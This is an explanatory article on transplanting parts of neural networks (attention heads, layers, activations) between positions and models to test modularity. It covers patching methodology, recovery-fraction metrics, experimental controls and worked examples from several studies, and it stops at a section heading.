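# Transplanting parts between heads, layers and models as a test of modularity in neural networks

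## What a transplant experiment is and what modularity predicts

In a transplant experiment, researchers move part of a trained neural network to a place where it did not develop and measure how much of its function survives. The part may be a single attention head (a small unit inside a layer), a run of layers, half a network, or only the numbers a unit produced on one input. Researchers mostly run these experiments to find out whether a network is modular, meaning that it consists of parts that have their own jobs and can still do them after being moved. The place a part comes from is called the donor, and the place it goes to is called the recipient.

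Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, carried out a simple transplant between two language models. The donor, UltraMedical, has 8 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and was made by training a general-purpose Llama model further on medical material. They copied layers 13 to 18 of UltraMedical's 32 layers over the same layers of that general-purpose model and did no training afterwards. On MedQA, a test of 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions, the general-purpose model's accuracy rose from 63.16% to 69.60%. UltraMedical itself scores 72.98%, so the six layers carried over about two-thirds of its advantage.

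The group then did the reverse, replacing the six layers in UltraMedical with the parent's. UltraMedical scored 73.84%, slightly higher than before but not a statistically significant change, although one might expect it to lose roughly what the parent had gained. Any account of modularity has to explain both why the six layers improved the parent's medical skill and why UltraMedical could do without them.

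### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this line of research are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector at each position then passes through the layers one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

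$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, Attn is the layer's attention module and MLP is its feed-forward block. The stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier parts have added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

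An attention module contains several heads, which work side by side and move information from one token position to another. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices settle where the information comes from: the head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position open to it, compares the query with each key, and converts the results into attention weights that add up to one. The value matrix extracts a short vector from each of those positions, often with 64 or 128 entries, and the head averages these vectors according to the attention weights. The output matrix then expands the average to the full length of the stream, where the head adds it. In symbols,

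$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h = W_O V A^\top$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the short vectors, $A$ holds the attention weights and $W_O$ is the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that the heads of one layer run independently and that their outputs simply add up. An experimenter can therefore lift out one head without disturbing the arithmetic of its neighbours in that layer.

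The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce one with many more entries, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (these entries are the block's neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's number of entries. Most current models also normalize the vector before each attention module and each feed-forward block, rescaling it to a standard size and multiplying each entry by a learned factor. This can spoil a transplant because the rescaling depends on the whole stream, so the same signal can reach a part at one strength in its old place and at another in its new one.

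Newer designs make transplants harder to perform or interpret. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a single head can't be cleanly separated from the others in its group. Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward block with many smaller blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues note that overwriting an activation in such a model may change which experts the router picks later. The effect of the new activation is then hard to distinguish from the effect of the change in experts.

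Within one standard model, a moved head or layer nearly always fits, because every layer reads and writes vectors of the same length, but it may not do anything useful in its new place. Take the sequence A B C A B, where the right continuation is C. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. A head in the second layer, called the induction head, uses this information at the final B to locate C and raise its score. If an experimenter moved the induction head's weights unchanged into the first layer, the head could not locate C, because the information about the preceding B would not have been copied yet.

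### Moving weights and moving activations

A weight transplant copies a part's matrices, so the part keeps computing in its new place, on every input, from whatever the recipient's stream contains. An activation transplant, also known as activation patching, copies only a result. The experimenter records the vector that a part produced in one run and uses it to overwrite a vector in another run. A weight transplant can fail because the part does not receive the input it needs or because later parts cannot use its output, whereas an activation transplant tests only whether later parts can use the output.

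Donor and recipient can lie close together or far apart, and what changes around the part depends on the distance.

| Donor and recipient | What usually moves | What differs at the new place |
|---|---|---|
| Two head positions in one model | Weights | Depth, and with it what the stream already contains |
| Two layer positions in one model | Weights | Depth, for attention and feed-forward block together |
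| Two models with a common ancestor | Weights | The surrounding layers, usually by a little |
| Two separately trained models | Activations, or half a network, through a fitted map | The coordinates of the stream, sometimes its length |
| Two prompts in one model | Activations | The text, and often the task |

Druzhinin (2026), in *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility*, found that some heads in an image-segmentation transformer still work when moved to nearby depths, but only if their own normalization and input preprocessing move with them. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) predicts that whole donor layers can work at many insertion points in text-generating models, because each position in these models draws only on earlier ones.

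### What modularity predicts

Modularity can refer to at least three properties, and whether such results count for or against it depends on which one is meant. Localization means that a function depends on a small, identifiable part of the network. Portability means that the part still performs the function when moved to another context. Composability means that an experimenter can combine moved parts and predict the result from what each does alone.

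A network can have one of these without the others. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a small network to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d. They then froze the network and searched for the weights needed for the first sum. Using only those weights, the network got the first sum right every time and the second sum right 1% of the time. Each addition had its own location in the network, but the network had learned to add twice instead of reusing one adder. The paper also warns that a network may reuse weights without composing them into a larger solution.

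If a function is localized in one part of a network, damaging that part should impair the function and spare others, and putting the part back should repair the damage. This doesn't imply that the part would work elsewhere. If the part is portable, transplanting it should give the function to a recipient that lacks it, and should improve the function more than transplanting an equally large part from elsewhere in the donor. The medical result above fits that prediction, although the rise from 63% to 70% doesn't by itself rule out that six other layers would have worked as well.

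Composability is a still stronger requirement. If transplant A raises a score by $\Delta_A$ and transplant B raises it by $\Delta_B$, the simplest prediction is that both together raise it by $\Delta_A + \Delta_B$, at least while the score has room to rise. Portable parts may fail this test for mundane reasons, such as occupying the same layers. Lee and colleagues traced mathematical reasoning in a sister model of UltraMedical to layers 15 to 22, which overlap the medical layers 13 to 18, so no recipient can hold both spans in full.

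Much of the evidence for modularity in language models comes from removing parts, which tests only localization. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons and overwrote their activations with values from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This is strong evidence that these models localize their abilities, but it doesn't show whether the same neurons would do anything useful elsewhere, because no parts were moved.

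Being able to read information out of a network is weaker evidence of modularity than being able to remove it without damaging much else. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) could tell which academic subject a question belonged to from the activations of three smaller models, with more than 85% accuracy, but they found no neurons dedicated to any subject. They did find dedicated neurons for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and silencing the neurons for one of these domains damaged that domain and almost nothing else.

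Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model needs for arithmetic with clock times. Removing them hurt the model's performance, and restoring the leading head's own activation repaired most of the damage (a recovery fraction of 0.82). Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This made the donor prompt's answer more likely, but the increase was even larger in a control where both prompts required the same computation. The head carried general information about the prompt, and the model did not switch from subtracting to adding.

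The medical exchange shows the opposite mismatch, because the part works after a move even though removing it does not reduce the donor's performance. Redundancy would explain this. If other layers in UltraMedical also encode its medical competence, they can make up for the loss, while the parent benefits from the one copy it receives. With a removal test alone, one would have wrongly concluded that layers 13 to 18 were unimportant.

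### The same information in different coordinates

A transplant can fail even when donor and recipient compute the same thing. Suppose a network represents that a noun is plural by shifting the residual stream in a certain direction. Which direction it uses matters little, as long as later layers read along the direction that earlier layers write to. A second network, trained from a different random start, may represent plurals just as well along another direction, spread over other entries of the vector. A layer transplanted from the first network into the second would then read along the wrong direction.

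For transformers one can make the point exact. Take any rotation matrix $R$. Replace every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$, and every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to it with $RW_{\text{out}}$. The stream is now $Rh$ instead of $h$, and each reading matrix produces

$$W_{\text{in}}R^\top R h = W_{\text{in}}h,$$

exactly as before. *ARO* (2026) shows that a common form of normalization, RMSNorm, does not upset this, provided that the same $R$ runs through the whole network, from the first embedding to the final matrix. The two networks compute the same function by construction. Yet a single layer copied from the rotated network into the original would in general fail, since it expects rotated input and writes rotated output. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves the matching statement about representations: two such networks can agree exactly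 after a change of coordinates and still have no agreement entry by entry.

Separately trained networks do seem to differ in this way. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million weights, each trained from its own random start. McCann applied a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations, to a copy it had not been trained on. It always did worse than guessing the average activation. After one fitted rotation between the two copies, it did nearly as well as on the copy it was trained on.

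Neurons inside the feed-forward block can be reordered but not freely mixed by a rotation, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore aligns two transformers with one rotation for the stream and a reordering of neurons and heads in every layer. Sometimes no such match exists. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks with similar outputs may have internal representations that really are dissimilar.

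The medical layers probably needed no adapter because UltraMedical started from its parent's weights and likely kept most of the parent's directions. Separately trained models lack that advantage, so researchers usually put a small fitted map, called a stitching layer, between the two halves. The drawback is that the stitching layer may learn to do part of the task itself.

A null result is weak evidence when no map translates between the donor's coordinates and the recipient's. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports copying single blocks, or just the embeddings, from a model trained on stories into models trained on code, then checking how well the recipients' activations matched brain recordings. Only two of 360 comparisons showed a reliable change. The paper does not conclude that single blocks carry nothing, because a transplanted block has to work with coordinates and normalization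 that differ from those it was trained with.

### Partial survival and scale

Transplants usually succeed only in part, and a partial success can have several explanations. When six transplanted layers gave the Llama parent two-thirds of the medical advantage, they may have contained most of a medical module, with the rest left behind. They may instead have contained the whole module but worked poorly with layers they weren't trained alongside. Or the parent may already have had much of the knowledge, and the new layers only made it easier to use. These explanations have different implications for modularity, and the score alone cannot distinguish between them.

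The other open question is whether results from small models hold in the largest ones. McCann's rotation result comes from the 70-million-weight Pythia models and a toy network of about 104,000 weights, and McCann says the remaining test is to replicate it in models with more than 10 billion weights. Barez and colleagues report that fine-grained methods, such as tracing individual circuits, can require impractical amounts of computation in the most capable models.

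Localization may get clearer as models improve. Han and colleagues found separate neurons for formal, social and physical reasoning in all six of their large models, while the much older and smaller GPT-2 separated only language from the rest. Armstrong and colleagues found that silencing a language's neurons did steadily more damage in larger models, from 1.5 to 7 billion weights, though their three models come from different families and differ in more than size. Neither group moved a part to a new place, so even if the trend is real, it has not been shown for portability.

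## Choosing the operation, the score and the controls

To design a transplant experiment, the experimenter first chooses the claim to test, then the part to transplant, how to move it, whether to allow any retraining, and how to score the result. Each choice limits the later ones, including the controls and the criterion for success, which the experimenter fixes before seeing a result.

### The claim, the part and the move

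Restoring a removed part tests only localization. Portability needs a new context, and composability at least two transplants.

The direction of the transplant also matters, even when donor and recipient are two runs of one model. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish denoising from noising. In denoising, the experimenter copies an activation from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, which has been altered just enough to change the model's answer. If the original answer returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it. In noising, the experimenter copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the original answer is lost, the activation that was replaced was necessary for it.

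Corrupting a part and restoring it can give conflicting results. Suppose a later part C works only when A and B both work. Corrupting A alone breaks C, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A fixes C, but corrupting A has no effect because B still works. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, create this second case. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, such self-repair made up for about 70% of the loss.

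Experimenters should choose the part to transplant using one set of data and test it on another. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) studied why models that take both images and text often fail to match a point in one picture with the corresponding point in another. In a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, Zhang used one set of items to find 32 heads that compare the pictures, and different items to test them. Zhang transplanted only the attention weights that these heads computed, not their value vectors. A result about such a narrow part doesn't automatically extend to the whole head.

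Choosing the layer for an activation transplant requires care, because an activation from a late layer already contains the results of everything before it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which copying the last block's output from a clean run of Mamba-130M, a small language model, into a corrupted run gave a recovery of exactly 1.000. This result was guaranteed because nothing after that block could undo the copy. It is a useful check that the code works, but it doesn't show what the block itself contributes.

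### Whether to retrain

Retraining after a move can repair a poor fit, but it can also teach the recipient the task from scratch. Zhang's results suggest how large the second effect can be. Training the query and key weights of the 32 chosen heads on 2,000 examples raised matching accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so about 25 points of the 28-point gain didn't depend on choosing the right heads.

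The cleanest design allows no further training after the transplant. If training is unavoidable, the fair comparison is a network that receives the same training without the move. Druzhinin used this control for relocated heads in an image-segmentation model.

### The score

Task accuracy is the easiest score to understand and often the one that matters most, but it changes only when an answer switches between wrong and right. A part that lifts the correct answer from fourth place to second adds nothing to accuracy, while a part with a small effect may look decisive if it moves the correct answer from a close second to first. Accuracy can also be too low to show differences between conditions. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) found that exact-match accuracy was zero in every condition, including the untouched model,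 and instead counted answers that contained the right word or phrase.

The change in log-probability is finer:

$$\Delta = \log p_{\text{after}}(y) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. It saturates once the model is nearly certain: going from a probability of 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3, but going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.1. It is also unspecific. If the answer is "Mary", a part that makes every name likelier will raise the score without helping to choose between Mary and John.

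Researchers often avoid that problem by using the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most, but they warn that it can rise when a transplant just breaks the model. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer the higher score, so damage that evens out all its scores will lower the wrong answer's score and look like a repair. Researchers can guard against this by checking the two answers' scores separately.

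The KL divergence compares the full output distributions of two networks:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $P$ usually comes from the intact network and $Q$ from the altered one, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It suits experiments that are supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, but it is a poor score for transplanting a new skill because it penalises any departure from $P$, including improvements. It also picks up changes in wording unrelated to the task.

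### The recovery fraction

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, so many studies convert them into a recovery fraction:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{transplanted} - \text{removed}}{\text{intact} - \text{removed}}.$$

A recovery fraction of zero means the transplant was no better than having no part there, and one means full repair. If the recipient never had the function, its own score serves as the "removed" score and the donor's as the "intact" score. The two-thirds figure for the six medical layers is a recovery fraction of this kind.

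The fraction becomes unstable when removal does little damage, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) warns that tiny changes in score can then produce enormous percentages. UltraMedical would be a hopeless case: replacing its medical layers raised its score by 0.86 points, so the denominator is negative. There are a few ways out:

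- *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops prompt pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one test. The cutoff should be set in advance, since it decides which cases count.
- *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports one of its controls in raw logit differences, because the clean and corrupted values were almost identical.
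- The authorship study asks only whether the model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one.

A very large denominator makes a transplant's score misleadingly high. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one point with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The reconstruction scored 98.2% when measured against setting the stream to zero, but the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. Zeroing the stream is so destructive that almost any substitute scores well by comparison.

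Recoveries above 100% have several causes. Quirke reports values of 1.02 and 1.04 for heads restored in their own prompts, and overshoots that small may be noise. Larger ones can arise when the experimenter restores the helpful parts but leaves out heads that normally work against the correct answer. They can also come from a broken baseline, as in the language-switching study, where a value above 100% reflected degenerate activations in the corrupted run. The transplant may also have made the recipient better than the intact network. Telling these cases apart requires the raw scores.

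### An invented example

Suppose an intact network answers 90% of questions correctly and 60% once a certain layer is gone. With a transplanted layer in the gap it answers 78%. These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented. The recovery is

$$\frac{0.78 - 0.60}{0.90 - 0.60} = 60\%.$$

That looks like the greater part of the function. Now suppose that a random part in the same place brings accuracy to 72%. By the same formula, it recovers 40%. Perhaps later layers simply work better when something of roughly normal size arrives from that position. Measured from the random part, the transplant recovers

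$$\frac{0.78 - 0.72}{0.90 - 0.72} = 33\%.$$

The 33% figure has the advantage of not depending on how the experimenter removed the layer. If a harsher removal method had cut accuracy to 30%, the raw recovery from the same transplant would have risen to 80%, while the recovery measured from the random part would have stayed at 33%.

Sample size also matters, because the whole case rests on the six-point difference between 72% and 78%. If the two scores came from separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of that difference would be about six points, and the result would be weak evidence. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error would be a little under three points. Asking both networks the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise.

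Random parts sometimes score well above zero. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), Labiosa, Buff and colleagues added typos and similar noise to prompts, then copied hidden states from the clean run into one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-14B, random states rescued 20.5% of the failed answers. Clean states in the last third of the layers rescued 42.3%, or about 27% if the scale is reset so that the random result is 0% and full rescue is 100%.

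### How corruption, metric and window change a result

Work on activation patching shows how much a finding can depend on these choices. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated several well-known experiments while varying one choice at a time. Each experiment compares a clean run, a corrupted run, and a corrupted run in which one activation is replaced with its value from the clean run.

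Zhang and Nanda first compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Earlier work with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle feed-forward blocks. They found the same peak, around layer 16, when they used noise. The peak almost disappeared when they swapped words instead, and across settings it was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

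Noise probably causes this partly by pushing the network into states that don't occur in normal use. Zhang and Nanda tested sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Certain heads normally put 58% of their attention on the right name, but under noise they split it between the two names, 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that steer this attention recovered all of the logit difference after a word swap (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Both tests transplanted clean activations and differed only in the corrupted activations around them.

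The choice of metric also changed the results. With swapped words, the last word of a fact's subject appeared 4.33 times as important as the middle words when scored by probability, but only 1.22 times when scored by logit difference. Probability can also miss parts that make the right answer less likely. One head in GPT-2 small is known to have this effect on the right name, but the corrupted run gave that name a probability of only 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, the head could barely lower it, and only the logit difference detected the effect.

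The third choice was the window, the number of neighbouring layers restored together. In the original noise-and-probability set-up, restoring several feed-forward blocks at once had a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. Neighbouring layers may do something jointly that none does alone, or the window may keep corrupted information out. Either way, the result can be attributed only to the window as a whole. The same is true of the six medical layers, because they were transplanted together.

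Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with word swaps as the corruption, logit difference as the score, and patching one layer at a time. They tested models with at most 6 billion weights. Noise usually gave a sharper peak than word swaps, but the reverse was true on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. The language-switching study found that two methods of corruption gave similar results in late layers but not in early ones.

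Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies on six design choices, including what replaces a removed part and at which token positions. No two studies made the same choices throughout, so there is little standard practice to rely on. Miller and colleagues argue that the method of removal partly defines the task. For example, replacing an activation with its average over similar sentences deletes what varies between those sentences and keeps what they share, such as ordinary grammar, while setting it to zero deletes both.

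### The controls

Zhang and Xin chose their controls by the rule that "each control isolates exactly one rival explanation". The main controls for transplants fit this rule well.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Leaves the place empty or fills it with an average | The recipient never needed the part |
| Self-transplant | Takes out the recipient's own part and puts it back by the same procedure | The procedure itself changes the score |
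| Random vector of equal norm | Inserts noise of the same length as the real activation | Any signal of the right strength would do |
| Shuffled donor | Inserts the donor's activation from a different input | Donor activations help in general, whatever their content |
| Untrained or reinitialized part | Inserts the same architecture with fresh random weights | The extra machinery helps, not what it learned |
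| Part from another layer | Inserts an equally large trained part | Any trained part would do |
| Equal extra training without the move | Trains an unaltered network for as long, on the same data | The training did the work |

Not every experiment needs every row of the table. Random vectors and shuffled donors are controls for activation transplants, and reinitialized parts are controls for weight transplants. Self-transplants take little compute and apply to almost every experiment. Zhang and Xin's self-transplant reproduced the untouched model's score exactly. Transplants between prompts need further controls, such as donor prompts that share the recipient's answer but not its task.

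A random control should match the real part in whatever else might explain the result. Zhang noticed that random heads in the same layers sent less than half as much attention from one image to the other as the chosen heads did, so the chosen heads might have scored higher only because they had more access to the other image. Zhang therefore built new control sets with similar amounts of cross-image attention, and the chosen heads still scored 2 to 4 points higher.

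The number of random parts also matters. A transplanted part that is no better than a random one still has a one in six chance of beating all five random parts in a comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each set of connections with 100 random sets of the same size, which lowers that chance to about 1%. Five can be enough when the gap is wide, as it was in Zhang's study. An experimenter who tries thirty positions and reports the best result should do the same for each random part.

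A failed transplant needs a control to show that the method could have succeeded. Labiosa and colleagues restored the clean states at all layers at once and treated a model's single-layer results as confirmed only if this rescued at least 80% of the failed answers. Phi-3.5 (100%) and Llama-3 (90%) passed, but Gemma-2-9B (60%) and Qwen2.5-7B (67%) did not, so a weak effect at a single layer in those two models might be due to the procedure rather than the layer. Quirke likewise does not count a run that fails its validity checks as evidence for or against transfer.

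### Fixing the criterion

Many scores and baselines are reasonable, so an experimenter who chooses among them after seeing the results can usually find one that looks like success. Zhang set a threshold in advance. A set of heads counted as sufficient if transplanting its attention recovered at least 25% of the gain from training, if the recovered gain stayed positive when Zhang repeatedly resampled the test items, and if it was larger than the gain recovered by each of five random sets.

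The main test used a Qwen model trained with small adapters in every layer, which had raised accuracy by about 35 points. Zhang inserted only the 32 heads' attention weights from this model into the untrained one. These weights recovered 0.35, 0.47 and 0.51 of the gain in three training runs, while those of random heads recovered between −0.04 and 0.07. In a second model, InternVL, the fractions were 0.28, 0.30 and 0.21, so one run missed the threshold. The heads also failed the matching test of necessity, because resetting their attention in the trained Qwen model removed only 0.13 to 0.17 of the gain. Both failures could have counted as passes under a looser criterion written after the results were known.

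### A checklist for published transplants

1. Which property does the paper claim, and does the move test it?
2. Did the researchers choose the part and its new position on different data from the test data?
3. Does the paper give the raw scores for the intact, removed, transplanted and random conditions? Without all four, a recovery percentage is hard to interpret.
4. How much damage did removal do, and what filled the gap? Very small and very large damage both distort the percentage.
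5. Does a self-transplant leave the score unchanged?
6. How many random parts did the researchers try, and did these match the real one in size, depth and signal strength?
7. If they trained anything after the move, did a control network get the same training?
8. Does the result survive a second score and another method of corruption or removal? If several layers moved together, does the claim concern the whole block?
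9. Did the researchers fix the threshold in advance, and do they report the runs that missed it?
10. If the transplant failed, did the same procedure succeed in a case where it should?

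## Moving attention heads within a model

Moving an attention head within one model largely avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates, because all layers share the same residual stream. The main uncertainty is whether the head still works at another depth.

### A head as two products

A head's four matrices matter only in pairs, as Elhage and colleagues showed. Let $x_j$ be the normalized stream at position $j$. The head then adds to position $i$

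$$\Delta h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ settles where the head reads, and $W_O W_V$ settles what it writes. Doubling every entry of the query matrix and halving every entry of the key matrix therefore changes nothing. More generally, Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that any invertible matrix $M$ applied to the queries cancels if its inverse transpose acts on the keys:

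$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The same kind of cancellation works between values and outputs. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that these cancellations and reordering the heads are essentially the only ways to change a standard attention layer's weights without changing what it computes. Rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, allow fewer such changes.

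A transplant should take all four matrices from the same head, because a query matrix from one head and a key matrix from another are generally incompatible. Two heads can also do the same thing with very different weights, so Li and Shen compare heads by the products of their matrices.

### Reordering heads within a layer

The outputs of a layer's heads add up, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. Swapping heads 3 and 7 of one layer, by moving all four matrices of each, doesn't change what the network computes.

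The output matrices are the easiest to get wrong. Most code stores them as one large matrix in which each head has its own block of columns. If the experimenter exchanges the queries, keys and values but not these blocks, the vector from head 3 passes through head 7's output matrix and enters the stream in the wrong directions. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) tested such exchanges numerically on a small network with four heads. Exchanging complete heads preserved the result to within $10^{-16}$, which is rounding error, whereas exchanging a single coordinate between two heads changed it. Even with just two heads of width four, 39,168 of the 40,320 possible reorderings of the eight coordinates mix the heads.

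A successful reordering is a good test of the code, but it isn't evidence of modularity. The heads' outputs are added together, so their order doesn't matter, even in an untrained network with random weights. The reordering does show that a head's number is arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* points out that even the division into heads is partly arbitrary, because one head can be split into two with the same attention pattern, each writing a fraction of the original output.

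### What changes at another depth

Moving a head to another layer changes the order of operations, so the guarantee no longer holds. The head receives a different input because the residual stream at the new depth contains the output of more or fewer layers. How much this matters depends on what the head reads. Moving an induction head to the first layer would remove the earlier head's output that its keys depend on but leave its queries mostly intact, judging by the account of the circuit in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024).

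An experimenter can partly correct for the change in normalization. Li and Shen show how to fold a layer's learned factors $\gamma$, which multiply the rescaled stream $\hat{x}$, into the matrices that follow:

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x}) = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,\hat{x}.$$

When a head's query, key and value matrices have absorbed $\gamma$, moving the head also moves its donor layer's factors, but not the rescaling itself. The relative effect of the head's output also depends on the stream's size. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, note that the stream tends to grow with depth, which makes it harder for late layers to change it much. The same head would therefore have a weaker relative effect if moved deeper.

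Moving a head can also separate it from the parts that read its output. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes a likely circuit in Pythia-160m, a small language model, in which an induction head in layer 4 passes information to a head in layer 6, which influences where a head in layer 9 attends. If the induction head were moved to layer 7, the head in layer 6 would run too early to read its output. The moved head could then appear useless even if it still computed the right thing.

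In models where groups of heads share keys and values, an experimenter can swap heads within a group or whole groups within a layer, but swapping single heads between groups pairs their queries with the wrong keys. To avoid this, the experimenter can move the whole group or give the moved head its own copy of the shared key and value matrices. Moving only the queries and outputs is also possible, but this tests only part of the head. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which copies heads between a base model and its fine-tuned version, treats the shared keys and values as a separate transplant.

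### Moving 200 heads in an image model

Druzhinin directly tested whether single attention heads still work when moved to a different layer. The network, SegFormer-B5, labels every pixel in an image, and Druzhinin had trained it to separate people from the background. He measured performance by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the average of the intersection over union for the two classes. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct answer assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The trained model scored about 0.960.

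Druzhinin moved heads only within the network's third stage, which has 40 blocks and 200 heads. With the weights frozen, the experiment compared three conditions: leaving a head in place (KEEP), removing it (DROP), and running it one block earlier or later (MOVE). Heads in the first and last blocks have only one neighbouring block, so there were 390 possible moves.

| Damage from dropping the head (mIoU) | Moves | MOVE beat DROP |
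|---|---|---|
| All moves | 390 | 181 (46%) |
| At least 0.00002 | 108 | 68 (63%) |
| At least 0.00005 | 42 | 38 (90%) |
| At least 0.0001 | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| At least 0.0002 | 6 | 6 (100%) |

Over all 390 moves, moving a head was no better than deleting it. But most of these heads contribute almost nothing, so they had little function to preserve. In the 282 cases below the lowest threshold, MOVE did better than deletion only 40% of the time, perhaps because a misplaced head that does nothing useful mostly adds noise. When a head did matter, its function usually survived the move to some degree.

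There are reasons to be cautious about the 38 wins out of 42. A loss of 0.00005 is five thousandths of a percentage point, and a moved head counts as a win if it recovers even a small fraction of that. The 42 moves also involve fewer than 42 heads, because most heads could move in two directions. Finally, the DROP score is used both to select the cases and as the baseline for MOVE. If a DROP score is unusually bad by chance, that case is more likely to pass the threshold and MOVE is more likely to win it. Measuring the damage on one set of images and comparing MOVE with DROP on another would remove this bias.

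The reinitialization control weakens the result further. Druzhinin also inserted newly initialized heads and found that moved heads did not always do better than these, though the paper gives no counts. Where a new head does as well, the benefit can't come from anything the original head had learned. Druzhinin therefore claims only that some useful heads can work at nearby depths.

### Tuning the moved head and its surroundings

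A second experiment tested whether a little training after a head is moved improves the results. Druzhinin moved 24 heads and compared each altered network with the original. Without training, the moves lowered mIoU by an average of 0.000025, and none of the 24 networks beat the original. Tuning only the moved head led to a larger average drop of 0.000067, though one network beat the original. Tuning the head together with the feed-forward block just before it raised mIoU by an average of 0.000141, and all 24 networks beat the original.

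The results support the conclusion that tuning the moved head alone was not enough. They give weaker support to the idea that a moved head works once the preceding block supplies it with suitable input, because the original network had received no extra training, and training alone can raise the score. In a later experiment, Druzhinin gave similar training to a network whose heads had all stayed in place, and its mIoU rose by about 0.0009. That training covered many more weights, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but some or all of the improvement in the 24-head test may have had nothing to do with the move.

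### The path that feeds a head

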